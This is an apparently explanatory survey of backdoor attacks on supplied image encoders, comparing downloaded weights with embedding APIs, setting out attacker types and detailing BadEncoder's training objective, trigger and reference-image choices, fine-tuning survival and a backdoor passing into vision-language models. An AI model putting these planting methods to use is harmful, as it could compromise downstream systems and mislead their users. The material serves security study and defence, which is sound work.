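# Malicious suppliers of image encoders: downloaded weights and embedding APIs compared

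## Image encoders and the two ways of supplying them

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding or feature vector, which captures what the image shows in a form that other programs can use. The same encoder can be used to sort photographs, search them or spot defects on a production line. Engineers call it a vision backbone when it forms the base of a larger system. Training a good encoder takes more images and computing power than most organisations have, so most builders of vision systems start from one that somebody else trained. Some download it from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish model files. Others send their images to an embedding API, a service that keeps the encoder on its own servers and returns only embeddings.

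Either way, the user depends on a supplier, and a dishonest supplier could hide behaviour in the encoder. Whether the user received what the supplier made is a separate question from whether the supplier made it honestly. A downloaded file can be identical to the supplier's original and still contain behaviour the supplier hid there.

### What an encoder computes

An encoder's embeddings normally have the same length whatever the picture. Meta's largest DINOv3 encoder, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) present in *DINOv3*, produces 4,096 numbers per image. A single number in the list rarely means anything that a person could read off. The information lies in how close one embedding is to another, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

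cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors pointing in opposite directions to 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction. Google's *Embeddings*, a guide for developers, recommends it because it depends only on the vectors' directions, not their lengths. Two photographs of stop signs should score high, while a photograph of a stop sign and one of a bowl of soup should score low.

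Encoders usually acquire this property through self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. In one common method, SimCLR, the trainers take a batch of N images and make two altered copies of each, for example by cropping and blurring at random. They then adjust the network so that the two copies of one picture get similar vectors and copies of different pictures get dissimilar ones. As Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) set it out in *BadEncoder*, the penalty for a matching pair i and j is

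−log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(cos(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

Here the z's are the vectors that a small extra network produces from the embeddings of the 2N copies, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the penalty distinguishes near vectors from far ones. The fraction approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0 when copy j is much closer to copy i than any other copy in the batch is. OpenAI trained its CLIP encoder on a related principle, using 400 million pairs of images and captions instead of pairs of altered copies.

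Such training is expensive because of the scale it needs to work well. For DINOv3, Meta began with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, a collection that few other organisations could assemble. One training run of the largest model took 61,440 GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about ten days on 256 of them. Siméoni and colleagues estimate that the whole project used roughly 9 million GPU hours, almost 150 times as much. Training CLIP took 432 hours on 592 older chips, according to *StolenEncoder* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2022).

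Liu and colleagues trained several small encoders on a single GPU in 12 to 27 hours each, using at most 105,000 images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. But an encoder that competes with the published ones is out of reach, and *SSLGuard* (2022) describes the cost of a powerful encoder as "prohibitive for individuals".

### The pipeline as h(f(x))

Write x for an image, f for the supplied encoder and h for the downstream classifier, the small model that a user trains on embeddings for a task of their own. The finished system is the composite h(f(x)). The encoder turns the image into an embedding, and the classifier turns the embedding into an answer. Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, use this notation and write the user's training step as

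minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ( h_θ(f(xᵢ)), yᵢ )

The xᵢ are the user's n training images, the yᵢ are their correct labels, ℓ is a penalty for wrong answers, and θ stands for the adjustable numbers inside h. The formula does not adjust f. An encoder whose weights the user leaves unchanged is called a frozen encoder.

Classifying traffic signs is a standard test case in this literature. Liu and colleagues built a traffic sign classifier on CLIP, using a public dataset with 39,209 training images and 43 kinds of sign. Suppose this classifier is given a photograph of a stop sign.

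1. The program resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels. With a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, the image is now 150,528 numbers.
2. The encoder f reduces these to an embedding of 1,024 numbers.
3. The classifier h, a network with two hidden layers of 512 and 256 units, turns the embedding into 43 scores, one for each kind of sign.
4. The highest score gives the answer, which with luck is "stop". This system got about 80% of its test images right.

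The user's part can be far smaller than this. In *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025), the classifier that separates real images from synthetic ones has 8,194 adjustable numbers. Each of the two classes has one weight for each of the embedding's 4,096 entries, plus one constant. Training the classifier on 2,000 images took less than five minutes on one consumer graphics card. Sometimes h needs no training at all. CLIP comes with a matching text encoder, so a user can embed sentences such as "a photo of a stop sign" and pick the one whose embedding is closest to the image's.

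Whoever controls the encoder f decides which images the user's system can tell apart, because the classifier h receives only the embedding f(x). If two images x and x′ have the same embedding, then h(f(x)) = h(f(x′)), however carefully the user labelled the data and trained h.

### Downloading the weights

An encoder's weights are the numbers it learned in training. The largest DINOv3 has 6.7 billion of them, and the smaller versions that Meta distilled from it have far fewer. In the download setting, the user picks an encoder on a hub and copies its weights file to a local machine. The user also needs code that specifies how the weights fit together. Many users get it from timm, an open-source Python library that defines many vision networks and can download matching weights. The user then runs f over the training images, trains h on the resulting embeddings and deploys both. The images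 stay on the user's own machines, and the supplier has no further role.

Instead of leaving the encoder frozen, the user may fine-tune it, which means continuing to train f itself on their own images. This also takes much less compute than the original training. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) adapts DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, to British wildlife-camera photographs in about 44 minutes on one GPU. Its energy figures exclude the pre-training already done by DINOv2's developers.

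### Calling an embedding API

With an embedding API, the user sends each training image to the service and stores the embedding it returns. The user then trains the classifier h on the stored embeddings, usually on an ordinary computer. The user does not send the labels, so the supplier sees the images but has to guess what the user wants them for. Because h works only on embeddings from the encoder f, the user must also send the service every image that the finished system classifies, for as long as the system runs.

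Google's Gemini Embedding 2 is a current example. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, announced it as a preview in March 2026 and listed classification among its uses. Löber, Loher and colleagues (2026), in *Building with Gemini Embedding 2*, reported its general release in April. The service accepts an image and returns 3,072 numbers unless the user asks for fewer. Amazon also offers image embeddings through its Nova models.

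Embedding APIs charge by the image. Liu and colleagues sent 291,128 images to Clarifai to train and test four classifiers on its embeddings. Clarifai charged $3.20 per 1,000 queries at the time, and they paid $931.60. Google lists a price of $0.00012 per image for Gemini Embedding 2, at which the same number of images would cost about $35. Price is now a weak reason to download an encoder instead, at least for projects of that size.

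The service can also replace the encoder. Google warns customers upgrading from its previous, text-only embedding model that the two models' embeddings are incompatible and that they must embed all their data again. Similarly, a classifier h trained on one encoder's embeddings does not work on another's. Customers would therefore notice if the service replaced f entirely, because their systems would break. Their systems would keep working if the service instead modified f in a way that barely changed the embeddings of ordinary images.

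Research papers call this setting Encoder as a Service (EaaS). The term comes from *StolenEncoder* by Liu and colleagues, which showed how a customer could copy a paid encoder by training a network to imitate its outputs. *SSLGuard* used the term in the same month, January 2022. *StolenEncoder* contrasts EaaS with Machine Learning as a Service, in which the provider also hosts the classifier and returns labels. *Out of Context* (2023) describes customers of these more familiar services submitting an image, naming a function such as face detection and receiving the result. In the notation above, the provider of a label service runs all of h(f(x)), whereas an EaaS provider runs f and leaves h to the customer. *ArmSSL* (2026) still draws the same distinction. In related research on text, EaaS also stands for "Embedding-as-a-Service", as in *WARDEN* (2024).

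### Published weights on a hosted server

A hosting company can run a published encoder for users who do not want to run it themselves. The idea is older than the term EaaS. *CloudCV* (2015) describes a service that ran CaffeNet, a publicly available network, on its own machines. Researchers could fetch the 4,096 values of one of the network's last layers through an API, so that they would not have to install a whole deep-learning framework to get them.

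An embedding API that serves published weights looks to the user like any other, but one party trained the encoder and another operates it, and the two need not know each other. *SSL-WM* (2022) addresses the trainer's risk that a cloud company might steal an encoder its owner uploaded. The user's risk is that either party could have altered the encoder. Unlike with a closed API, however, the user can download the same weights, run a few images through them and compare the results with what the host returns.

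### Backdoors, triggers and kinds of access

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Suppose the traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor whose trigger is a small white square. It classifies clean signs as well as any other classifier, but if somebody puts a white square sticker on a stop sign, it labels the sign "priority road", the class the attacker picked in advance. Jia and colleagues devised a way to plant such behaviour in the encoder itself, and they give a patch in the bottom right corner of the image as an example of a trigger. Such a patch has a fixed position and size in the image file, whereas a real sticker's appearance changes with distance, angle and light, which makes the attacker's job harder.

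Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (images with the trigger that h assigns to the attacker's class) / (all images with the trigger)

If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 stickered signs "priority road", the rate is 95%. An evaluation should compare this with the rate for a clean encoder, because any classifier will put some of those images in that class by mistake. It should also report accuracy on images without the trigger, since a user would soon discard an encoder that performed badly on ordinary pictures.

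How well a user can look for a backdoor depends on their access. With white-box access, a user can read the weights and compute gradients, which show the direction to change each pixel to push the output towards a chosen result. With black-box access, a user can only send inputs and read outputs. Users who download an encoder have white-box access to f, while users of an embedding API have black-box access. Both have full access to h, which they trained themselves.

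Someone with only black-box access to an encoder can still estimate its gradients, but this takes many queries. Fu and colleagues wanted to construct images whose embeddings matched a chosen one, using only an encoder's API. To estimate each gradient, they moved the image slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, compared the two results, and averaged over 100 such directions. Each image took 100 steps and therefore 20,000 queries, whereas someone with the weights could compute each gradient directly. The 50 images they needed per encoder required a million queries, which they priced at no more than $100.

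| | Downloaded weights | Embedding API | Published weights, hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The user, and anyone else who downloads them | The supplier | The publisher, the host and anyone who downloads them |
| Who runs the encoder | The user | The supplier | The host |
| Who can change the encoder later | The user; the supplier only if the user downloads a new version | The supplier, at any time | The host, at any time; the publisher only if the host adopts a new version |

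## Malicious suppliers and the attackers they are confused with

A malicious supplier trains an image encoder, deliberately puts a backdoor in it, and releases or serves it. Other attackers can compromise an honest supplier's encoder by altering its file, breaking into the hub that distributes it, or planting images on the web for the supplier to train on. Papers often treat all these attacks as one "supply-chain" threat, but the attackers control different things, and a check that stops one may not stop another.

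### The two attackers in BadEncoder

In *BadEncoder*, Jia and colleagues consider two attackers. One is an "untrusted service provider" that plants a backdoor in its own encoder and shares it with customers, which makes it a malicious supplier in the sense above. The other is a malicious re-publisher, a third party that takes a clean encoder from an honest provider, adds a backdoor and publishes the result, for example on GitHub.

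The supplier and the re-publisher work in much the same way. Each starts from a clean encoder and modifies it using unlabelled images and at least one picture of the class that the trigger should produce. The supplier can reuse the images it trained the encoder on, while the re-publisher may have to use others. Neither sees the user's training data or interferes with the training of the downstream classifier h, so both have to choose a task and a class in advance, such as traffic-sign recognition and "priority road", and hope that some users build a classifier for that task.

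The "service provider" in this threat model hands over its weights, and Jia and colleagues do not discuss an API. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) extends the threat to APIs, citing Jia and colleagues for the claim that embedding services are vulnerable to backdoors. The extension is sound for a frozen encoder, because the classifier h receives the same embedding wherever the encoder f runs.

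An API also lets a dishonest supplier leave the encoder alone and tamper with its output. Liu and colleagues considered a provider that alters each embedding before returning it, in order to frustrate customers who try to copy the encoder. The same control would serve an attacker. If r is a photograph of a "priority road" sign, the service could return

g(x) = f(r) if x contains the trigger, and f(x) otherwise

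A customer's classifier would then label any stickered stop sign "priority road". This takes some ordinary code and no retraining. A careful attacker would vary the embedding slightly, because identical embeddings for different images would look odd. The supplier could also restrict the behaviour to one customer or one afternoon. A supplier who publishes weights on a public hub cannot do this, because everyone downloads the same file.

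Some attacks work only on downloaded weights. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) plants a backdoor that stays dormant until the user fine-tunes the encoder. Customers of an embedding API cannot fine-tune the encoder, so they would never activate the backdoor.

### What counts as an untrusted source

Jia and colleagues write that their attack is "only applicable when a downstream customer uses an image encoder from an untrusted ...". In everyday English, an untrusted source is one the customer has reason to doubt, so this limit would mean that people who stick to well-known companies are safe. Security researchers usually call a party untrusted when their analysis does not assume it is honest, whatever its reputation. In that sense, the limit means little more than that the attack needs a dishonest source.

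The second reading fits the paper better, because it names Google, Facebook and OpenAI as examples of companies that train and share encoders. Jia and colleagues put backdoors into copies of Google's and OpenAI's encoders to show that this was possible, and they did not suggest that either company had done so.

Later papers treat the limit in different ways:

- **Dropped.** Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *GhostEncoder*, repeat the two attackers but leave out the limit. They write instead that obtaining completely trustworthy encoders is "an exceedingly challenging issue". Jin and colleagues also set no such limit in their threat model. They point out that the attacker's release can look like an ordinary general-purpose encoder, so the victim need not have chosen anything strange.
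- **Widened.** Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, cover any encoder that is "unverified but publicly accessible". Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, write of third-party encoders "with uncertain provenance", and they count poisoned web data as a source of backdoors, which brings in honest suppliers too.
- **Kept.** Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, repeat the limit almost word for word. Their attacker is the provider that pre-trains the encoder.

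So the field has not settled on a scope, and the wider wording is not based on new evidence about suppliers. In all these papers the researchers plant the backdoors themselves, so their experiments test what an attacker could do, not whom to trust. The term "uncertain provenance" also conflates where a file came from with whether its maker was honest.

### Four other attackers

**An attacker who poisons web data** controls some of the images that an honest supplier trains on, and nothing else. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues demonstrated such an attack by pasting a small coloured square onto every training image of one class, for instance Rottweilers, in a dataset with 100 classes. When a training method matches two crops of the same picture, and one contains the square while the other contains only dog, the encoder learns to associate the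 square with the dog.

Saha and colleagues then trained a classifier on the embeddings and pasted the square onto test images. When the encoder was trained with a method called MoCo v2, the average number of images wrongly put in the target class rose from 14 to 2,383 across five choices of class. With two older methods that do not match up crops, the average stayed below 50. The poisoner cannot choose the supplier's training method, whereas a malicious supplier can use whichever suits the attack.

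Poisoning every image of a class would be hard for an outsider, but an attack on CLIP-style training, which uses images and captions, needs far less poisoned data. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, poisoned 0.01% of a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, or about 230 pairs, and reached an attack success rate of 100%. Their encoder classified only about 17% of ordinary test images correctly, so the result may not carry over to encoders in practical use. They also cite an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of a web-scale dataset for $10. Such datasets are often lists of links, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new pictures at the old addresses.

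A data poisoner plants images in an honest supplier's training data to create a backdoor in the encoder. The supplier then passes the backdoor on to users, whether it provides the encoder as weights or through an API. A supplier that plants such images in its own training data uses the same technique, but is a malicious supplier.

**An intruder at the hub** controls the file after the supplier has uploaded it. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a way to authenticate models as they load, assumes an honest provider and an attacker who compromises the hub, intercepts the file on its way to or from the hub, or alters it on the user's disk. All of these attacks work through the weights, so they reach an API's customers only if the company behind the API loads its encoder from the compromised hub. The hub's own staff could do the same damage without breaking in.

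**A malicious employee of the supplier** might control the training data, the training code or the finished weights, depending on their job. The supplier then releases the compromised encoder under its own name, as downloadable weights or through an API. From outside, this looks exactly like a malicious supplier. The difference matters to the company, which can look for the culprit, and to anyone deciding whether to trust its next release. Contractors can be in a similar position. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) point out in *Atlas* that suppliers often rent the computers they train on, and that a malicious operator of those computers could poison the data while preparing it.

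**An author of malware hidden in a model file** targets the user's computer. Many model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain code that runs as soon as a program opens the file. The attacker in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) needs little more than a Hugging Face account and a malicious file that passes for a genuine model. The file may contain a harmless encoder or no encoder. This attack does not work through an embedding API, because the customer receives a list of numbers and does not open a model file.

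A newer format, safetensors, stores the weights without executable code. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that the format addresses this kind of malware but not malicious behaviour in the model itself. A backdoor in an encoder consists of ordinary weights, so a safetensors file can contain one.

Two recent attacks fall between malware and a backdoor in the weights. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), the attacker re-uploads a model with its weights unchanged but adds a wrapper, code around the model that changes its behaviour under hidden conditions. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), the attacker changes the model's definition, the code that specifies how the weights fit together. Both count as backdoors because the behaviour appears only under conditions the attacker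 chose. But a user who takes only the weights from the download, and gets the code from a separate library such as timm, avoids the attacker's code, which would not help against a backdoor in the weights.

### Hard cases

#### A trigger that nobody planted

Huang, Erfani and colleagues found what looks like an accidental backdoor. They trained a CLIP-style encoder on CC3M, a public collection of about three million captioned web images, and ranked the images by how isolated their embeddings were. Many similar pictures of a birthday cake ranked near the top, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". There were 798 of them, about 0.03% of the dataset, which is several times the share that had been enough for a deliberate attack.

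Starting from one of the cake pictures, they then used optimisation to find a pattern that would pull any image's embedding towards that caption. When they pasted the pattern onto unrelated photographs, their own encoder matched the photographs to the cake caption 92.38% of the time. They repeated the search on a public encoder from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP, and got 98.92%.

Optimisation can find patterns that fool a clean encoder, so Huang, Erfani and colleagues also ran a comparison. They searched for a pattern that would produce "a photo of great white shark" and got success rates of only 45.37% and 13.09% in two attempts. This supports their interpretation but does not prove it. The shark searches started from random noise, whereas the cake search started from a picture of a cake, and it is partly correct for an encoder to detect a cake in an image with a cake-like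 pattern on it. They also counted the cake pictures in CC3M, but the OpenCLIP encoder was trained on a larger collection, CC12M.

If the finding holds, OpenCLIP's users are exposed, since anyone who reads the paper can try the cake as a trigger. But OpenCLIP is not a malicious supplier, because nobody meant to put the trigger there. A user who finds a trigger in an encoder therefore cannot conclude from it alone that an attacker planted it. The trigger may come from a photograph that too many websites copied, and a supplier caught with a deliberate backdoor could claim that it did.

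#### A supplier that a state compels

If a government orders a company to secretly put a backdoor in its encoder, the company is still a malicious supplier by definition, because it trains and releases the encoder and knows what is in it. Its reluctance may matter morally and legally, but it makes no difference to the user. The company would find it easier to follow the order discreetly through an API, where it could serve the backdoored encoder to a single customer. If the government instead recruits one engineer without the company's knowledge, the attacker is an insider.

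#### A host that swaps the encoder

A hosting company that promises to run a published encoder might secretly run a different one. The most likely motive is to save money, and Spoczynski and colleagues list serving a smaller model than promised among the ways providers can cheat. This is dishonest, but it doesn't make the host a malicious supplier, because switching to a cheaper encoder doesn't add a backdoor. A host that substitutes a backdoored copy is acting as a malicious re-publisher, but through an API.

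A comparison with the published weights would expose a cheaper substitute. Fu and colleagues' method addresses a harder problem, which is to identify which of several candidate encoders a finished system uses when only its final answers h(f(x)) are visible. It might expose a host that switched to another of the candidates. A doctored copy of the right encoder would be much harder to spot, because whoever doctored it would have made it behave like the original on ordinary images.

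### Checks that could tell them apart

| Party | Can act through | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious supplier | Weights and API | An audit of its training data, code and staff |
| Malicious re-publisher | Weights; an API only if a host runs the altered copy | Comparison with the original supplier's file |
| Web-data poisoner | Weights and API, by way of an honest supplier | A search of the training data |
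| Hub intruder | Weights; an API only if its operator loads from the hub | The supplier's digital signature on the file |
| Insider at the supplier | Weights and API | The supplier's own logs and code reviews |
| Malware author | Weights files | A scan of the file, or a format without executable code |
| Host that swaps the encoder | API | Comparison with the published weights |

Users can carry out the comparisons, signature checks and file scans themselves, but these all concern what happened to the encoder after it left the supplier. If the supplier, an insider or a data poisoner added the backdoor earlier, the supplier signs the backdoored file and the signature is valid. Tests of the encoder's behaviour might still reveal a trigger, but not who put it there.

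To separate those three, an investigator has to see how the supplier made the encoder. Someone who holds the training data can find poisoned images easily in some cases. Huang, Erfani and colleagues scanned CC3M in about 15 minutes on four GPUs. When they removed the most suspicious 10% of the images and retrained, the attack success rate fell below 1% for most of the triggers they tried. Users of a finished encoder rarely have its training data, so this check is mainly useful to suppliers.

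*Atlas* proposes using secure hardware to produce a signed record of each step in a model's production, so that an outside auditor can check that nobody skipped, added or altered a step. This could expose an insider or a contractor who interfered outside the agreed procedure. The prototype covered the fine-tuning of two language models, a far smaller job than training an encoder like DINOv3.

An accurate record of the training run would not expose a supplier whose agreed procedure was itself malicious. Such a supplier could post poisoned images on the web, collect them along with millions of others and, if anyone found them, claim to be the victim of a data poisoner. The files and records would look the same if that claim were true, so an investigator would need evidence about people, such as who registered the websites and who at the company knew about the trigger.

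## How a supplier can build a backdoor into an encoder

A supplier who runs an embedding API can imitate a backdoor with a little code that swaps one embedding for another, but one who hands over the weights has to train the behaviour into the encoder itself. Jia and colleagues developed a way to do this in *BadEncoder*, and researchers still measure newer attacks and defences against it.

### Three conditions on the embeddings

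The attack retrains a copy f′ of a clean encoder f, using unlabelled images, a trigger t and a reference image r of the attacker's class, such as a "priority road" sign. If x⊕t is the image x with the trigger pasted onto it, the training looks for the f′ that minimises

L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂

with

L₀ = −(average over x) cos( f′(x⊕t), f′(r) )

L₁ = −cos( f′(r), f(r) )

L₂ = −(average over x) cos( f′(x), f(x) )

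Because of the minus signs, each term is lowest when the two embeddings in it point the same way. Minimizing L₀ moves the embeddings of images with the trigger towards that of the reference image. Minimizing L₁ keeps the reference image's embedding close to the one the clean encoder produces. Minimizing L₂ does the same for ordinary images, so that users see no loss of quality. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight L₁ and L₂, and Jia and colleagues normally set both to 1.

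The user then unknowingly completes the attack by training the classifier h on real "priority road" signs. This teaches h to label the part of the embedding space where these signs land as "priority road". Images with the trigger land in the same part, so h gives them the same label.

As a toy example, suppose an embedding has only two numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Suppose also that the user's classifier labels arrows below 45° "stop" and arrows above 45° "priority road".

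| Image | Direction under f | Direction under f′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 10° | 11° |
| Stop sign with a white square | 15° | 78° |
| Reference photograph of "priority road" | 80° | 80° |

Under the clean encoder, adding the square hardly changes the stop sign's embedding. Its similarity to the reference photograph's embedding is cos 65°, or 0.42, and the three terms add up to −2.42. Under f′, the similarity is cos 2°, or 0.999, and the sum is almost −3, its minimum. The ordinary stop sign is still at 11° and still gets the right label.

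The example also shows why L₀ is not enough. Training could fully satisfy L₀ by moving both the marked stop sign and the reference photograph to 30°, but the classifier would then label both of them "stop". L₁ prevents this. Without L₂, training could satisfy L₀ and L₁ by sending every picture to 80°, but the classifier could no longer tell any signs apart.

### What the experiments found

Jia and colleagues used SimCLR to train a ResNet18, a fairly small network, on either CIFAR10 or STL10, two collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then added the backdoor, using one reference image from the internet. The trigger was a white 10-by-10-pixel square in the bottom right corner of each 32-by-32-pixel picture, covering about a tenth of it. They then froze the encoder and trained classifiers on its embeddings.

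The main test used an encoder trained on CIFAR10 and a classifier trained on STL10, with "truck" as the attacker's class. With the backdoored encoder, the classifier labeled 99.73% of images containing the square as "truck". With a clean encoder, it labeled 10.38% of them as "truck", about what chance would give with ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary images was 76.18% with the backdoor and 76.14% without it, so a user who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

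The success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73% across all six combinations of training dataset and task. The comparison with a clean encoder matters most for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Clean encoders already put 37.53% or 46.11% of the marked SVHN images in the attacker's class, because that class, the digit one, is the most common in the dataset.

Jia and colleagues also removed each term in turn from the main test:

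| Terms in the training | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without L₀ | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without L₁ | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without L₂ | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Removing L₁ weakens the attack without destroying it, probably because L₂ keeps similar pictures in place, so the reference image moves less. Removing L₂ spoils the accuracy and also stops the trigger from producing "truck", because the damaged system no longer recognises the truck in the reference image.

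The unlabelled images need not resemble the encoder's original training data. When Jia and colleagues used 10,000 photographs of food, the success rate was still 98.15% on STL10, though it fell to 93.27% on traffic signs and 84.80% on house numbers. A re-publisher who has never seen the supplier's data is therefore at only a small disadvantage. One encoder can also carry several backdoors. Using a differently coloured square for each of three tasks gave success rates of 93.35% on traffic signs and 100% on the other two.

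These encoders were tiny, so Jia and colleagues repeated the attack on copies of two published ones. For an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, a square covering about 5% of the picture gave a success rate of at least 98.93% on all three tasks. For OpenAI's CLIP, the success rate was at least 99.33% with trained classifiers and 99.82% with classifiers built from sentences alone. Accuracy always changed by less than two percentage points.

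The sentence-based results for traffic signs mean little, because that classifier was right only 30% of the time even with the clean encoder, and nobody would deploy it. The STL10 classifier worked, with an accuracy of 94.60% before the attack and 92.80% after it.

Later attacks have mostly been designed to make the backdoor harder to notice. *BackdoorIDS*, by Huang and colleagues, describes one that hides the trigger in the fine detail of a picture and another that makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble ordinary ones. The paper also examines attention, the weight a network gives to each part of a picture. When the trigger is present, nearly all of the attention goes to it. Covering other parts of the picture then hardly changes the embedding, but once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding jumps back towards that of the real content.

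### How much depends on the reference image

The attack makes triggered images look like the reference image, not like the attacker's class as such. It works only if the user's classifier recognises what the reference image shows. Jia and colleagues tested this with three photographs of trucks from the internet:

| Reference image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| First truck | 99.73% |
| Second truck | 11.64% |
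| Third truck | 0.23% |
| All three together | 99.24% |

The classifier recognised the first truck and misclassified the other two. The result for the third is far below the 10.38% that a clean encoder gives. The trigger probably still worked in that case, but made the classifier assign nearly every image to the same wrong class as that photograph instead of the class the attacker intended.

The attacker has to pick the photograph before the user's classifier exists, so they can't check that the classifier will recognise it. Using several photographs largely solves this problem, because the classifier only has to recognise one of them. But the 99.73% figure comes from a lucky or well-chosen photograph, and an attacker who used only one photograph could fail completely.

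Other groups' attempts to repeat the attack suggest that the reference image is sometimes misclassified in practice. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) reports a success rate of 0.2% using the published code with an encoder trained on STL10 and a classifier for CIFAR10. Jia and colleagues had reported 98.51% for that combination, and Han and colleagues got 97.03%. *GhostEncoder* (Wang and colleagues) reports 94.35% for it but only 23.37% on house numbers, where Jia and colleagues had reported 97.64%. A misclassified reference image would explain both low rates, although other differences between the experiments could too. The attack clearly works, but a success rate near 100% is not guaranteed.

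### What happens when the user fine-tunes

*BadEncoder* tests only frozen encoders, which are the only kind an API's customers can use. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them, which may overwrite the backdoor.

Sha and colleagues found that fine-tuning can make a backdoor largely ineffective. They trained a classifier on top of an encoder with a backdoor from *BadEncoder*. With the encoder frozen, the attack's success rate was 99.8%. When they fine-tuned the whole system instead, the rate fell to 12.7%, close to the level of a clean encoder, after one pass through the training images, which took about 14 seconds of GPU time. Many users already fine-tune to improve accuracy, so Sha and colleagues described this as a defence that requires no extra work.

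Han and colleagues found that fine-tuning a backdoored encoder can lower accuracy on ordinary images when the user has little data. They fine-tuned backdoored encoders on 2,000 clean images, 4% of the original training data, before building classifiers. The attack's average success rate over six combinations fell from 97.67% to 17.54%, but accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 76.30% to 68.17%.

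Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In separate tests by Sha and colleagues on complete classifiers with other backdoors, the backdoor survived 100 passes through the data at a low rate. At a high rate it disappeared in a single pass, though accuracy fell somewhat. Someone who uses a low rate to preserve what a good encoder has already learned may therefore preserve the backdoor as well.

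Unlike the attack used in these experiments, one by Jin and colleagues was designed to survive fine-tuning. They started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned every layer to sort aerial photographs into 45 kinds of scene, with "parking lot" as the attacker's target class. Fine-tuning reduced the success rate of an earlier attack, FAB, from 97.25% to 22.40%, but raised that of the new attack from 0.01% in the released model to 87.05%. In a single test of lighter fine-tuning, on a smaller network and a different task, updating just 2.54% of the weights brought the new attack's success rate to 54.98%.

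The attacker does not need the user's own images. When the attacker prepared the attack with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another, the success rate was 94.11% for the ResNet-50, 61.04% for CLIP and 55.78% for DINOv2. However, the attacker needs a good guess about the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared one encoder for house numbers and fine-tuned it on handwritten digits, which have the same ten labels. The trigger changed only 0.04% of the answers it was meant to change, compared with 45.22% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers as expected.

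It therefore matters whether users fine-tune the encoder, and researchers describe common practice differently. Sha and colleagues write that users commonly do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Secure Transfer Learning*, 2025) write that users with limited computing power typically train only the last few layers, which leaves the encoder frozen or nearly so. Both accounts are plausible for different users. One GPU is enough to adapt an encoder like DINOv2, but a phone or a small on-site computer may not have enough memory.

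A supplier of weights therefore has to guess which users will fine-tune the encoder, how much and for what task. The original 2022 method is enough for an API supplier, who doesn't have to make these guesses, provided that the reference image works.

Fine-tuning also depends on the user's own images being clean. Zhang and colleagues consider a dishonest provider that supplies both the encoder and the images for the user's task, with the same trigger in each. Cleaning the encoder might then achieve nothing, because the user would reintroduce the backdoor by training on those images.

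### Encoders inside vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in ordinary sentences. It typically consists of an image encoder, a language model and a small network that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. Developers often use somebody else's encoder and keep it frozen. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many researchers use, contains an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP family, and MiniGPT-4 contains one called EVA.

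Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, asked whether a backdoor in the encoder alone would carry over to such a system. Like BadEncoder, their attack, BadVision, makes the encoder give nearly the same output for a picture with the trigger as for a target picture the attacker chose. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, too little for a person to notice.

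When the target image was the Mona Lisa, LLaVA described a photograph of a bus at a bus stop as a painting of a woman with a beautiful smile. The language model was unaltered and correctly described what the encoder had passed to it. The attacker therefore does not have to write the false answers in advance, and the system can answer follow-up questions about the wrong picture fluently and consistently.

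Liu and Zhang measured this with a picture of a cat on a carpet as the target, counting a success whenever the caption mentioned what the target showed. The success rate was 100% for LLaVA on each of five image collections, and 98% or 99% for MiniGPT-4. They also ran LLaVA on standard benchmarks:

| LLaVA-1.5 | Clean encoder | Backdoored encoder, ordinary images | Backdoored encoder, images with the trigger |
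|---|---|---|---|
| Caption quality (COCO) | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 |
| Correct answers to questions (VQAv2) | 78.5% | 78.4% | 35.1% |

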